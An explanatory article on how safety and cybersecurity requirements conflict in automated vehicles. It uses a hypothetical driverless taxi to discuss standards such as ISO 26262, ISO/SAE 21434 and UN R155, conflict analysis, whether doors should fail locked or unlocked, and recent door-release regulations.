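# Conflicts between safety and security requirements in automated vehicles

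## What do safety and security each require of an automated vehicle?

An automated vehicle's computers control its steering, acceleration and braking for all or part of a journey. Safety requirements protect people from unreasonable risk of harm when a part fails, when the system reaches the limits of its design, or when it misjudges a situation. Security requirements protect the vehicle from deliberate attacks, mainly through its electronics, data and sensors. The two often support each other, since an attacker who takes control of the steering could cause a crash. But they can also conflict. For example, the doors should open for rescuers after a crash but stay locked to thieves, and checking that a sensor reading is genuine can delay braking.

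Such clashes are easy to miss because different people usually write the safety and security requirements. Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher, in *Impact of security on safety*, describe two disciplines with separate regulations, standards and cultures. Sabaliauskaite, Bryans and colleagues (2024), in *TOMSAC*, add that the teams sometimes use the same terms for different things. "Risk" is an example. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the United Nations rules on vehicle cybersecurity, defines it as the potential for a threat to exploit a weakness and so harm an organisation or a person, which covers the theft of a maker's software even if nobody gets hurt. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of driverless vehicles in the EU, calls a risk unreasonable when it is higher for occupants and other road users than with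 a human-driven vehicle in comparable service. Co-engineering means developing the two sets of requirements together, or at least with planned exchanges between the teams.

### A driverless taxi

One example of an automated vehicle is a driverless taxi that carries passengers within one city district. It has cameras and a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. A perception computer turns their data into a list of vehicles, people and obstacles and, in this simplified taxi, also plans the path and calculates how hard to brake. A brake controller applies the brakes, and a door controller operates the locks and door motors. All three are control units, embedded computers that each do one job in a vehicle.

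The control units exchange short messages over a CAN bus, a shared network that carries every message to every unit. Each message has a label that identifies its subject, such as a braking demand or a wheel speed, but does not prove which unit sent it. Any device on the bus can therefore send a message with the braking label, and without some further check the brake controller will act on it. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues note that the designers of the CAN bus made it very reliable but did not have security in mind.

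The taxi has two more external connections. Mechanics use the diagnostic port, a socket in the cabin, to read fault records, test parts and load software. Staff in a control room use the remote assistance link, a mobile data connection, to help when the taxi gets stuck. Under the EU regulation, a remote operator may ask the taxi to stop, or confirm a manoeuvre the system proposes while the taxi is standing still, but may not drive it.

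Nearly everything on this list is also part of the taxi's attack surface, the points where an attacker can try to influence it. An annex to Regulation 155 lists threats that include malicious CAN messages, floods of messages that block the bus, devices plugged into the diagnostic port, tampering with sensors and manipulation of remote functions.

### Stopping when nobody can take over

In an ordinary car, a driver-assistance function that fails can switch itself off because the driver is there to carry on. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues point out in *Synchronisation of an Automotive Multi-Concern Development Process* that this is no longer an option when no human supervises the driving. The system then has to be fail-operational, meaning it must keep performing its function after a failure, perhaps in reduced form. The taxi's brakes and steering must keep working long enough for it to stop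 somewhere tolerably safe.

Engineers call what the automated driving system does when it can no longer drive normally its fallback. The state that the fallback is meant to reach is the minimal risk condition, in the EU regulation a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash". The 2022 text requires the taxi to head for this state after a failure that prevents it from driving, and at the edge of the conditions its makers designed it for, such as heavy snow or the boundary of its district. It must aim to do the same after a collision, and passengers must have a way to request it. On the way there the taxi should aim to slow by no more than 4 metres per second each second, and stop in the safest place that traffic and road allow. A severe failure permits harder braking. Afterwards the taxi stays where it is until its self-checks or an operator confirm that the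 cause has gone. (The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March 2026.)

That definition leaves much open. In June 2026 the UN adopted its first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles, which take effect in January 2027, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026). Under draft guidance for those rules, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should end fully stopped with the parking brake on. The acceptable end states range from stopping in lane, which affects the traffic behind more, to driving to the nearest parking spot. The standard on levels of driving automation distributed by the German standards body DIN includes a case in which a vehicle with no human backup loses all power and still reaches a minimal risk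 condition. To do this, the vehicle needs brakes that work without power.

### From a hazard to a safety requirement

The main standard for dangerous faults is ISO 26262. It covers hazards caused by malfunctions in the electrical and electronic systems of series-production road vehicles, but not how well those systems perform when nothing is broken. The 2018 edition is still the published one. On 14 October 2026, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2026) opened a twelve-week ballot on a draft of the next edition's Part 8, which covers supporting processes.

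Under ISO 26262, safety requirements start from a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). The team describes the function, lists the ways it could malfunction, and pairs each malfunction with the driving situations where it could occur. It then rates each combination on three scales: how severe the injuries would be, how often the vehicle is in that situation, and how well the people involved could still control the outcome. Together the ratings give an integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest, or no level if ordinary quality management is enough. The level determines how rigorous the later design and testing must be.

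One of the taxi's functions is to brake when the perception computer demands it. A possible malfunction is that the demand never arrives, because a connector has worked loose or the perception computer has crashed. If this happens at 50 km/h on a city street as a pedestrian steps off the kerb, the injuries could be fatal. The taxi spends most of its operating time on city streets with pedestrians. Controllability gets the worst rating because nobody on board has a brake pedal; with a human driver, the rating might have been milder. Together, these factors give level D.

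The team now writes a safety goal, which states what must not happen without prescribing a design: the taxi shall not keep moving after it has lost the ability to brake on demand. The next step gives the task to parts of the vehicle. Here the brake controller shall detect the loss of braking demands and stop the taxi on its own. The last step makes this precise enough to build and test. With invented but plausible numbers, the technical requirement might read:

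*The perception computer shall send a braking message every 10 milliseconds, even when the demand is zero, with a running counter and a checksum. If the brake controller receives no valid message for 50 milliseconds, it shall brake at 4 m/s² until the taxi stands still.*

The checksum is a short number computed from the message, so if a bit flips on the wire, the two no longer match. The counter reveals lost or repeated messages. At 50 km/h the taxi travels about 0.7 metres during the 50 milliseconds of silence and another 24 metres while braking. That is too far to avoid hitting a pedestrian directly in front, which is a reason to brake harder, as the EU rule allows if the failure is severe. Stopping blind in the lane is a crude fallback, and a real design would probably add a second computer that could still steer to the kerb.

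A vehicle can also be dangerous when all its components work, for instance if the perception computer mistakes a pedestrian under a large umbrella for a signpost. ISO 26262 does not apply here because nothing has failed. ISO 21448, which ISO published as a full standard in 2022, covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Schmittner, Ma and colleagues describe its subject as a hazardous decision without a fault in the system, for instance because a sensor performs too poorly or an algorithm has limits. The EU regulation calls the corresponding property operational safety and also lists fog, low sun and foreseeable misuse by passengers or other road users as causes.

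### From a threat to a security requirement

ISO/SAE 21434 is the corresponding standard for cybersecurity. According to SAE International's *ISO/SAE21434 Road Vehicles* (2021), it sets requirements for managing cybersecurity risk in a vehicle's electronics from concept to decommissioning, without prescribing a particular technology. The first edition, from 2021, is the current one. In *Roadmap and development status*, Krzeszewski (2025), a co-convener of the joint working group, expected work on a second edition to begin in 2026 and take three years or more.

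The security counterpart to HARA is the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). The team identifies the assets worth protecting and the damage that would follow if someone compromised them, then works out who might do so and by what path. It rates each threat for impact and feasibility. Impact covers financial, operational and privacy losses as well as injuries, so the analysis includes many threats that a safety team would not consider. Feasibility depends on factors such as the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment the attack requires. The two ratings give a risk level, and the team decides whether to avoid, reduce, share (with an insurer, for instance) or retain the risk.

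In the taxi, the braking message is an asset, and its integrity matters most. If someone forges it, the taxi may fail to brake, or brake hard for no reason. For example, a passenger alone in the cabin could plug a small device into the diagnostic port and use it to send braking messages with a demand of zero. If the port connects directly to the CAN bus, the attack needs some preparation but only seconds of access, and a passenger has far longer than that during a ride. The impact is severe and the feasibility is not low, so the team chooses to reduce the risk.

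From this follows a cybersecurity goal: the brake controller shall act only on genuine braking demands. The security requirement that implements it might read:

*Every braking message shall carry a message authentication code and a freshness value. The brake controller shall discard any message that fails either check.*

A message authentication code is a short value that the sender computes with a secret key. A valid code shows that the message is genuine and unaltered. The freshness value, a counter or time stamp that the code also covers, stops an attacker from replaying a recorded message. The checksum and counter in the safety requirement cannot stop an attacker, because anyone who knows the format can compute a correct checksum for a forged message.

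ISO/SAE 21434 describes how engineers should manage such risks, and Regulation 155 makes managing them a legal condition of sale in countries that apply it. The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries, trailers and motorcycles that have at least one control unit. The manufacturer needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, valid for at most three years, and an "exhaustive" risk assessment for each vehicle type. The approval authority must refuse approval if that assessment is missing, and it tests a vehicle to check the documented measures.

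The regulation leaves open whether the taxi's braking messages need authentication codes. Its annex requires vehicles to verify the authenticity and integrity of diagnostic messages and of messages from other vehicles or roadside equipment. Measures to detect malicious messages on the internal network only "should be considered". The manufacturer must still protect the vehicle against every risk that its own assessment identifies, so the need for codes depends largely on how candidly the team rated the risk from the passenger with the plug-in device.

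### Random faults and deliberate attacks

The safety and security analyses have a similar form but treat likelihood differently. Hardware wears out at measurable rates. Engineers test thousands of connectors or chips, collect field returns, and estimate how many will fail per billion hours. ISO 26262 builds on these estimates, and its target for a level D safety goal is less than one violation through random hardware failure per hundred million hours of operation. Software bugs and design errors have no such rate, and Skoglund and colleagues describe how the standard relies on a rigorous process and testing to guard against them.

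Engineers can also use failure rates to calculate how much redundancy reduces risk. If each of two braking channels has a one in ten thousand chance of failing in a year, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same year is one in a hundred million. An attacker can invalidate this calculation if both channels run the same software, because a single flaw makes both vulnerable. The same flaw is also present in every other taxi in the fleet, whereas a loose connector stops only one taxi.

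Timing matters just as much. Suppose the taxi spends 2% of its driving time inside junctions. A random failure that is equally likely at any moment then has a 2% chance of happening in a junction, but an attacker can wait until the taxi enters one. Bloomfield and colleagues met this problem when they analysed a research vehicle and included attackers among the possible causes of hazards. An attacker could choose when to trigger the emergency brake by sending false data to the vehicle's planner, and the middle of a junction may be a dangerous place to stop. The HARA rating for how often a situation arises is therefore a poor guide to risk when an attacker can choose the situation.

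They also had to decide how capable an attacker to assume, because an attack's likelihood of success depends on it. They chose sophisticated attackers with expert knowledge of the system, reasoning that anyone can buy a vehicle once it is on sale, take it apart and practise on it. A taxi sold only to fleet operators might be harder to get hold of, though a damaged unit from a scrapyard may be enough to study the software.

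Attackers also learn from each other and adapt to defences, whereas a connector's failure rate does not change because engineers have found a way to tolerate the failure. An attack's feasibility rating can therefore go out of date as soon as someone publishes a new technique. For this reason, Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to keep the risk assessment current, to monitor vehicles on the road for attacks and new weaknesses, and to report at least once a year on whether their protective measures still work.

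## When do a safety requirement and a security requirement really conflict?

A safety requirement and a security requirement can be independent, conditionally dependent, mutually reinforcing or antagonistic, and only antagonism is a conflict. *A Model-based Approach to Interdependency between Safety and Security in ICS* (Li and Hankin, 2015) credits this list to *Modeling safety and security interdependencies with BDMP* (Pietre-Cambacedes and Bouissou, 2010). The list is now often cited from *A survey of approaches combining safety and security for industrial control systems* (Kriaa, Pietre-Cambacedes and colleagues, 2015).

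Two requirements are independent if meeting one makes no difference to the other. For example, the taxi's seat belts protect passengers in a crash, and encryption keeps their trip records private. Kriaa's doctoral thesis (2016) gives a reason to look for such pairs, which is that engineers too often assume a safety analysis will also reveal security risks.

Under conditional dependence, one requirement can only be met if the other is. The taxi cannot reliably brake for pedestrians if a passenger can forge its braking messages, so its safety depends on security. Security can also depend on safety. Kriaa describes an industrial accident in which safety alarms take priority on the operators' screens and keep them from noticing an intrusion. Staff in the taxi's control room could similarly miss an attack while dealing with a collision.

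Mutual reinforcement means that one measure serves both safety and security. Kriaa's example is a message authentication code that replaces a checksum. The code detects accidental errors as well as tampering, so the taxi's braking message may not need a separate checksum.

Safety and security requirements are antagonistic when meeting one makes it harder to meet the other. Kriaa repeats a story from *Addressing Safety and Security Contradictions in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sun, Mohan and colleagues, 2009) about a European luxury car that thieves stole unusually often. A captured thief explained that the doors unlocked if he jumped on the roof. The designers had made the doors unlock after a roll-over, which the car detected from the weight on its roof. The story does not name the manufacturer, so it is hard to check, but the mechanism is plausible.

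The same measure can appear under several of these headings. For example, an authentication code reinforces error detection but takes time to compute, which may delay braking. It therefore makes more sense to classify pairs of requirements than to label a measure good or bad for safety.

Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*, tightened the four definitions. They worked with the harmful events that requirements are supposed to prevent:

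- Event B depends conditionally on event A if B always occurs when A does.
- Two events reinforce each other if neither appears without the other in any combination of causes that leads to the overall harm. Preventing either one then blocks that route.
- Two events are independent if the probability of both is the product of their separate probabilities, and they do not reinforce each other.
- Two events are antagonistic if they share a cause that brings about one of them when it is present and the other when it is absent. With a building's door, an intruder walks in if it is unlocked, and people are trapped in a fire if it is locked.

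An ordinary fault tree, the diagram safety engineers use to trace a failure back to its causes, cannot express antagonism, because it combines causes only with "and" and "or", and antagonism needs a "not". A team could draw a correct fault tree and a correct attack tree of the door and see no conflict in either. Kolb and colleagues compared 14 modelling methods and found that none had introduced a new construct for interactions between safety and security. They called these interactions "still ill-understood".

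Their definition of antagonism also leaves the circumstances unstated. A locked door traps people only if there is a fire, and an unlocked one is a risk only if an intruder tries to get in. To decide whether two requirements conflict, engineers have to ask when each one applies.

### A test for conflict

Suppose a safety requirement has the form "if A then X" and a security requirement has the form "if B then not X". When only one of A and B holds, the vehicle can satisfy both requirements, because the other requirement doesn't apply. When both hold, the vehicle would have to do X and not do it. In symbols, (A → X) and (B → ¬X) together imply ¬(A ∧ B). The requirements therefore conflict if the vehicle can encounter a situation in which A and B are both true.

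*Goal-conflict detection based on temporal satisfiability checking* (Degiovanni, Ricci and colleagues, 2016) uses the same idea for software in general. It defines a boundary condition as a circumstance that is feasible in the system's domain but in which the goals cannot all be satisfied. Software can search for boundary conditions if the requirements are written in formal logic. *A Consistency Analysis Method for Traffic Sequence Charts* (2024) notes that ISO 26262 also obliges car makers to write requirements that contradict neither themselves nor each other.

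Take this safety requirement for the taxi:

*While the taxi is moving, the brake controller shall act on braking demands.*

The security team proposes two requirements of its own:

*If someone has altered the brake controller's software without authorisation, the controller shall not act on braking demands.*

*While new software is loading, the brake controller shall not act on braking demands.*

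Both security requirements seem to contradict the safety requirement, but only the one about altered software necessarily does. An attacker can alter the software in advance and delay the effect until the taxi is on the road, so the taxi may be moving when it detects the problem. It must then either keep using a brake controller that an attacker may control or go without brakes.

The requirement about loading causes no conflict if the taxi loads software only when parked. The design has to guarantee this, for example by preventing loading from starting until the parking brake is on and keeping the brake on until the new software has passed its checks.

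That answer depends on how the taxi detects that it is parked. Suppose the brake controller relies on unauthenticated speed messages from the CAN bus. An attacker could send a false speed of zero, start loading at 50 km/h, and create the situation the design was supposed to exclude. A safety engineer who considers only faults might therefore accept a pair of requirements that a security engineer would reject. The two teams need to agree on which situations the vehicle can encounter, including those an attacker can cause.

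The car with the weight sensor in its roof failed for a similar reason. "Unlock after a roll-over" and "stay locked while parked" hardly ever apply at the same time, because parked cars seldom roll over. But the designers implemented "after a roll-over" as "when there is weight on the roof", and anyone can put weight on the roof of a parked car. So engineers should repeat the test when they turn a general requirement into a technical one that specifies a sensor and threshold.

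The test gives only a yes or no answer. The team still has to estimate from the HARA and TARA how often the two conditions will coincide and how much harm would follow.

### Contradictions, shortages and side effects

The altered brake software is a direct contradiction, where one requirement demands an action that the other forbids. Other conflicts arise because there is too little time or computing capacity to meet every requirement. *Supervised Semantic Similarity-based Conflict Detection Algorithm* (2022), a paper on finding conflicts in requirements documents, describes such resource conflicts. It also notes that the field has no widely accepted formal definition of a conflict, and that some conflicts involve three or more requirements.

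For example, the taxi's perception computer has to finish planning every 10 milliseconds. With invented numbers, planning takes 6 milliseconds on an empty street and 9 at a crowded junction, and computing authentication codes for the outgoing messages adds 2. The total of 8 milliseconds fits on the empty street, but at the junction it rises to 11 and the braking message is late. The two requirements don't directly contradict each other, because a faster processor would let the computer meet both. A test drive on quiet roads would probably miss the conflict.

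Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Joint safety and security risk analysis in industrial cyber-physical systems*, give authentication as an example of antagonism because it lengthens the time needed to reach a safety-critical function. By the stricter test, a delay is a conflict only if it exceeds the latency budget. Li and Hankin draw a related distinction between conflicting states and conflicting effects. A state of the system is conflicting if it is safe but insecure, or secure but unsafe. A change has conflicting effects if it raises the system's score on one property and lowers it on the other, where the score is the number of desirable conditions the system meets minus the number of undesirable ones. Adding authentication might lower the safety score while the taxi still meets every safety requirement, which makes the score useful as an early warning. However, each condition counts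 equally, so a flickering display lowers the score as much as a failed brake does.

A safety measure can create a new security weakness, and vice versa. The taxi must discard braking messages that fail authentication and stop when valid ones cease. These requirements are compatible, but an attacker who floods the bus can block the valid messages and make the taxi stop wherever the attacker chooses, with both requirements satisfied. Comparing the two requirements will not reveal this, so the security team has to repeat the threat analysis with the emergency stop as a possible target. If the team then requires that no outsider can make the taxi stop, the written requirements will conflict too.

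*Safety Graph* (2026) describes attacks of this type in industrial systems, where the prescribed response to a physical fault opens a new way in. The researchers modelled faults, attacks and safety responses together for Tennessee Eastman, a standard research model of a chemical plant. A fault tree and an attack graph had shown the critical failure as unreachable. The combined model revealed a route to it, and the researchers confirmed each step on a live test bench. Their result suggests that an analysis can miss such attacks if it doesn't consider what an attacker could do after the safety response. Because the study covers a chemical plant, it doesn't show how common such routes are in vehicles.

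Li and Hankin give a hypothetical case in the opposite direction. Sensors on a pipeline monitor the pressure, and the pump and valve must both shut down if a reading is abnormal. If an attacker jams the normal connections, a backup reaction still shuts down the pump and valve. Then someone installs a security patch that accidentally blocks the backup. The patch may well fix the intended flaw, but the pipeline no longer has any protection against a jammed network.

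Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues (2025) account for changes like this in *From Bouncing Break-ins to Frictional Firewalls*. Their example is an automotive braking system, and they start from a HARA and a TARA. Because teams often carry out the two analyses separately, a security feature may compromise a safety requirement, or the combined requirements may be impossible to satisfy. They use a small logical framework to classify these interactions, taking into account whether requirements are still satisfied after the system changes. For instance, the taxi's braking requirement might hold until the team adds authentication codes and then fail, even though nobody has edited it.

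Their classification generalises what software engineers call feature interaction, where two features each work alone but at least one fails when they are combined. In a hybrid car, for example, regenerative braking, which slows the car by charging the battery, can interfere with the anti-lock brakes. Arnaboldi and colleagues suggest that knowing the possible interactions can help designers who never write a requirement in formal logic. This modest claim is reasonable, but the worked example behind it does not show that engineers would find more conflicts this way.

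### A list of likely trouble spots

Engineers who are about to compare hundreds of requirements need some idea of where to start. Menon and Vidalis (2021), in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, offer a list for safety-critical systems in general, arranged mainly by stage of development and use. These are some of its entries, in shortened form:

| Area | Usual safety view | Usual security view |
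|---|---|---|
| Diverse components | Different components doing the same job prevent a single point of failure | More components and suppliers give attackers more places to start |
| Timing | The longest running time must be predictable | Random delays can stop attackers from inferring secrets from running times |
| Maintenance | Every change needs revalidation | Prompt patches are essential |
| Shutdown under attack | A sudden shutdown can prevent the system from degrading gradually | Switching off and restoring a backup may be the best response |
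| Incidents in progress | Stop the harm as soon as possible | It can be worth letting an attack run to learn about it |

Menon and Vidalis warn that a particular system will not necessarily have a conflict in every area on the list. If the random delay in the timing entry can never exceed half a millisecond, for example, engineers can add that to the longest running time and check that the total still fits. Shutdown under attack is harder when the taxi is moving, because it needs its brakes and steering until it has stopped, but a parked taxi can switch off.

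Some of the other entries describe differences in outlook that need not produce opposing requirements at all. One is that accidents are usually obvious at once while a security breach can go unnoticed for a long time. This matters for monitoring, but a vehicle can have both crash detection and intrusion detection. The list is therefore best used to choose which requirements to examine. (Menon and Vidalis also propose a remedy, overlapping layers of protection.)

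### Fast patches and slow revalidation

The maintenance entry concerns how people work on the vehicle. Suppose a researcher publishes a flaw in the software that handles the taxi's remote assistance link. Menon and Vidalis point out that the likelihood of a compromise changes as a weakness becomes publicly known and as patches become available. Even releasing the patch can help attackers, who can compare the old and new software to see what changed and attack vehicles that have not yet installed the patch. The security team therefore wants every taxi patched within days.

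The safety team has reasons to wait. Its evidence applies to the version that engineers analysed and tested, and a small change can invalidate part of it. For example, a patch that checks the length of every incoming message adds a little processing time. If the same processor also runs a braking task, that task may now miss its deadline when many messages arrive at once. An update with this fault would reach the whole fleet at once, just like the original flaw. Safety engineers also use past performance to estimate how likely software is to fail, and the new version has none. Engineers must therefore revalidate the effect of new code as rigorously as the system's criticality demands, as Menon and Vidalis describe.

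The two positions might be written as the requirements "install a patch for a serious flaw within seven days" and "install no software before revalidation is complete". The operator can satisfy both if revalidation takes five days. If it takes six weeks, the requirements conflict from the end of the first week, and the operator has to choose between running the taxis on software with a known flaw, running them on software without complete safety evidence, and keeping them in the depot.

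How long revalidation takes depends partly on the design. Menon and Vidalis mention modular safety cases, in which engineers argue for the safety of each component separately. If the remote assistance software runs on its own control unit and cannot disturb the brakes, the team may not have to retest the braking system after patching that software. But this argument holds only as long as the components do not interfere with each other, and an attacker who controls one of them will try to make it interfere with the others.

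The same difference in habits affects the engineers' own tools. Safety teams try to keep compilers and other development tools unchanged throughout a project, because each change needs an impact assessment, but attackers may be able to exploit tools that nobody patches for several years. Safety engineers are also used to sharing details of accidents and near misses so that others can avoid them, while security engineers may withhold details of a weakness until other operators have had time to fix it.

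## When part of the vehicle fails, should it unlock or lock?

Designers have to decide in advance what each part of a vehicle will do when it fails. A fail-safe part goes to the state that best protects people from harm. A fail-secure part goes to the state that keeps unauthorised people or commands out. A fail-operational part, like the taxi's brakes and steering, keeps working. The survey *Cybersecurity and Safety Co-Engineering of Cyberphysical Systems* gives the example of an automatic door that should fail open for safety but locked for security.

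The safe or secure state depends on the function and the situation. If the driverless taxi loses power while parked on a slope, its parking brake should be on. If the same brake clamps the rear wheels at 50 km/h on a wet road, the taxi may skid. Unlocked doors protect people after a crash, but at 50 km/h a child could open one by pulling the handle. In the depot at night nobody is inside, so the doors may as well fail secure.

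The right state can also change within a second. A latch holds a door shut, and a lock stops the handle from releasing the latch. During an impact the latch must hold so that nobody is thrown out, and moments later people must be able to release it. A rule such as "release the doors on impact" would therefore be unsafe even if theft were not a concern. In December 2023 Tesla's engineers saw a door unlatch in a side-impact test, on the side away from the impact, according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. A 2021 software release had accidentally left out the function that keeps the doors latched during a crash. Tesla recalled the affected Model S and Model X cars and restored the function over the air, according to its *Update Vehicle Firmware to Correct Door Lockout Functionality*.

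### Why a moving taxi can't just switch off

Off is a safe state for many machines, such as a factory press, but a taxi that loses power at 50 km/h keeps rolling. If it slows at 0.2 m/s², a plausible figure for coasting on a level road, it takes more than a minute and nearly half a kilometre to stop. If its steering and brakes are electric and have no backup, it can't be steered or braked during that time.

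Some brakes are fail-safe by design. On many heavy lorries, air pressure holds the parking brake's springs back, so a loss of air applies the brake. The vehicle may then stop in a tunnel or on a level crossing. The taxi's steering and brakes therefore need a second power supply. A moving taxi also has no simple safe state when its brake controller receives a command it cannot verify, because either obeying or ignoring the command could cause harm in some situations.

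The doors don't have to perform a continuous task, and a mechanical handle can open them without electricity. But someone still has to decide when the handle should work.

### The crash signal as a way in

Many cars lock their doors once they are moving. *UN Regulation No. 95* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which covers side impacts, defines such a system as one that locks the doors at a pre-set speed or under another condition the manufacturer chooses. The doors should unlock again after a crash. *Proposal for Supplement 3 to the 03 series of amendments* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2013) records a change to the side-impact tests that allowed for systems that unlock the doors automatically after a crash.

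In the taxi, acceleration sensors detect the impact, the airbag controller identifies it as a crash, and the door controller receives a message to unlock the doors. *Securing the Automobile* (Pike, Sharp and colleagues, 2015) uses this chain to explain why it is hard to keep a car's networks apart. Door locks would normally be a minor function, while crash detection is highly safety-critical, yet the two have to communicate. Earlier researchers had broken into cars through the CD player, Bluetooth and the mobile connection. In those cars, every control unit could reach every other, directly or through a unit that bridged two networks. An attacker who got in by any of these routes could try to send the crash message and unlock the doors.

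Pike and colleagues recommend that a bridge forward only messages the design explicitly permits, and that cars authenticate commands to the locks. Permitting only certain messages does not help much here, because the bridge has to let the crash message through. Authentication would stop a forged message, but not a thief who fools the sensor, as the man who jumped on the luxury car's roof did.

### When is unlocking the better choice?

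The door controller receives a crash signal and cannot be certain that it is genuine. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Doors stay locked | Doors unlock |
|---|---|---|
| **Real crash** | People may be unable to get out, and rescuers lose time: harm T | People can get out and rescuers can get in: no added harm |
| **False signal** | No added harm | An intruder may get in: harm E |

T and E are averages. Most crashes don't trap anyone, and not every false signal ends in a theft. Let p be the chance that a signal reports a real crash. Staying locked then has an expected harm of p × T, and unlocking has an expected harm of (1 − p) × E. The doors should unlock when

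p × T > (1 − p) × E, which is the same as p > E / (T + E).

Suppose, for illustration, that staying locked after a crash is on average 100 times as harmful as opening to an intruder. The threshold for unlocking is then a 1/101 chance, or about 1%, that the crash signal is real, so the doors should unlock even if 98 of every 100 signals are false. This explains why a designer who thinks only about faults will nearly always choose to unlock.

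An attacker who can produce the signal at will lowers p. For example, a hypothetical taxi fleet might have 10 real crashes a year and 5 false signals from faulty sensors. Here p is 10/15, or 67%, far above the threshold. Now suppose thieves learn to fake the signal and do so 2,000 times a year. The number of real crashes stays the same, but p drops to 10/2,015, or about 0.5%, so the rule favours keeping the doors locked. It does so once there are more than about 995 attacks a year. Passengers in all 10 real crashes would then face locked doors, so it would be better to make the signal harder to fake, which raises p again.

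The ratio of T to E also varies. For an empty parked taxi, T is close to zero, so there is hardly any reason to unlock. If a passenger is alone in the taxi at night and someone outside wants to rob them, E is much larger than the value of a stolen bag. If T is then only 5 times E, the threshold rises to 1/6, or about 17%. A controller that detects whether the taxi has passengers, and whether it was moving just before the signal, can therefore make better decisions than one that always uses the same threshold.

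One weakness of the rule is that it treats p as fixed. Thieves will fake more crash signals if this unlocks vehicles with valuables inside, so p would probably fall faster for a delivery van full of parcels than for a taxi. Engineers who estimate p from past false alarms will overestimate it if thieves haven't yet learned to fake the signals.

### People trapped by electronic doors

There is better evidence for the size of T than for E. *Tesla's electronic doors are forcing a rethink of car safety rules* (Kovac, 2026) reports that in December 2025 Bloomberg identified at least 15 people who had died in crashes in which Tesla doors could not open. The count doesn't establish how many would have survived with a working door. Kovac also describes a Model 3 owner whose electronic door controls failed after a head-on collision and a fire. The owner couldn't find the manual release, climbed into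 the back and escaped through a rear window.

That owner petitioned NHTSA, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, to investigate the 2022 Model 3. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which closed the case in July, describes a mechanical lever in front of the window switches on the front doors. The illustration in the owner's manual does not label the lever, and the rear doors have no mechanical release. NHTSA accepted that a hidden release could lead to death or severe injury when the power fails, but it denied the petition. It had found one complaint, the petitioner's own, among about 179,000 cars. The lack of other complaints is weak evidence that the problem is rare, since owners who have never needed the lever have little reason to complain about it.

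A power failure can also trap occupants without a crash. In September 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into the Model Y after parents reported that children had become trapped in the back seat when the 12-volt system died, according to Electrek. Unlocking the doors on a crash signal would not have helped these children.

In the cases with a reported cause, the doors stayed shut because the power failed or people couldn't find the release, not because a security requirement kept them locked. The cases show how bad it is to be locked in, but not how often security requirements cause it. They are still a warning for driverless taxis. NHTSA notes that Tesla's manual explains the lever, but a taxi passenger has not read the manual, may never have sat in that model and has no driver to ask.

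### New rules on door releases

China has gone furthest. Its mandatory standard GB 48001-2026, published in January 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Li (2026), in *China tightens vehicle safety rules with new door handle standard*, reports that every door except the tailgate must have a mechanically released handle on both the inside and the outside. Gasgoo's *Mandatory Standard for Auto Door Handles Released with Comprehensive Details* gives more of the requirements:

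- People inside and rescuers outside must be able to open the door by hand, without tools, even after the airbags have fired or the battery has overheated.
- The inside handle must be in plain view, on the door or within 300 mm of its edge, with a permanent high-contrast label at least 10 mm by 7 mm.
- The outside handle must withstand a force of 500 newtons and still work.
- Doors with electric release must open mechanically both in a test with the power off and after a crash test.

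Already approved models have until 1 January 2029 to comply, according to *车门把手强制国标落地倒计时* (2026) from the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻. Meanwhile, in August 2026 China's market regulator announced the recall of more than 4 million cars, nearly 2.98 million of them Teslas, because the emergency release inside blends into the trim. The releases work, but people may not find them in time (Popa, *China is recalling millions of EVs*, 2026). Most manufacturers will add warning labels, and several will also change the unlocking software and make the windows drop automatically after an impact. This helps people escape, but a false crash signal could then open a window as well as unlock a door.

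On 10 October 2026 the industry ministry proposed going further by banning fully hidden handles and checking innovative designs more closely, according to AsiaOne's *China proposes stricter car design, testing rules* (2026). Potter's *China Could Fully Stop Production Of Cars With Hidden Door Handles* adds that semi-hidden handles could stay if they work mechanically and leave room for a hand. Manufacturers of models already on sale would have until 1 July 2027 to submit extra technical evidence.

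The United States has only started to consider rules for emergency door releases. The existing federal standard for door locks and latches is mainly meant to keep people from being thrown out in a crash, and NHTSA found nothing in it about where an emergency release must be or how to label it. The agency has granted a separate petition, from November 2025, for a rule requiring a "robust and obvious door egress system" in all vehicles. Granting the petition commits NHTSA to gathering evidence but not to issuing a rule. Kovac quotes a safety campaigner who says other vehicle rules have taken up to 15 years. A House committee advanced a bill in May 2026 that would force NHTSA to act, but neither chamber had passed it by late July.

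Under draft terms dated June 2026, Germany would chair a UN working group on emergency door opening. The group would first amend the regulations on door latches and interior fittings, then add requirements to those on frontal, side and pole impacts for getting people out after a crash (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

### What the usual remedies leave exposed

A mechanical inside release is the best remedy because it removes the dependence on p. It works without power, software or a crash signal, so an attacker has no signal to forge and cannot use the electronics to lock people in. But it only helps someone who is conscious, strong enough and able to find it. A small child or an injured passenger still needs a rescuer. It may also let a passenger open the door in moving traffic. The design can prevent this by blocking the handle above a certain speed, but the block can fail.

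Thieves can also use the inside handle, by breaking a window and reaching in. To prevent this, some cars have a "full locking system" (the term used in the UN rules on door latches, as published on EUR-Lex), which disables the inside handle until someone operates the lock. This protects an empty car but can trap anyone still inside, so the severity of the conflict depends on how reliably the car can detect that it is empty. A seat sensor may miss a sleeping child, so a designer might reasonably leave this function out of a taxi.

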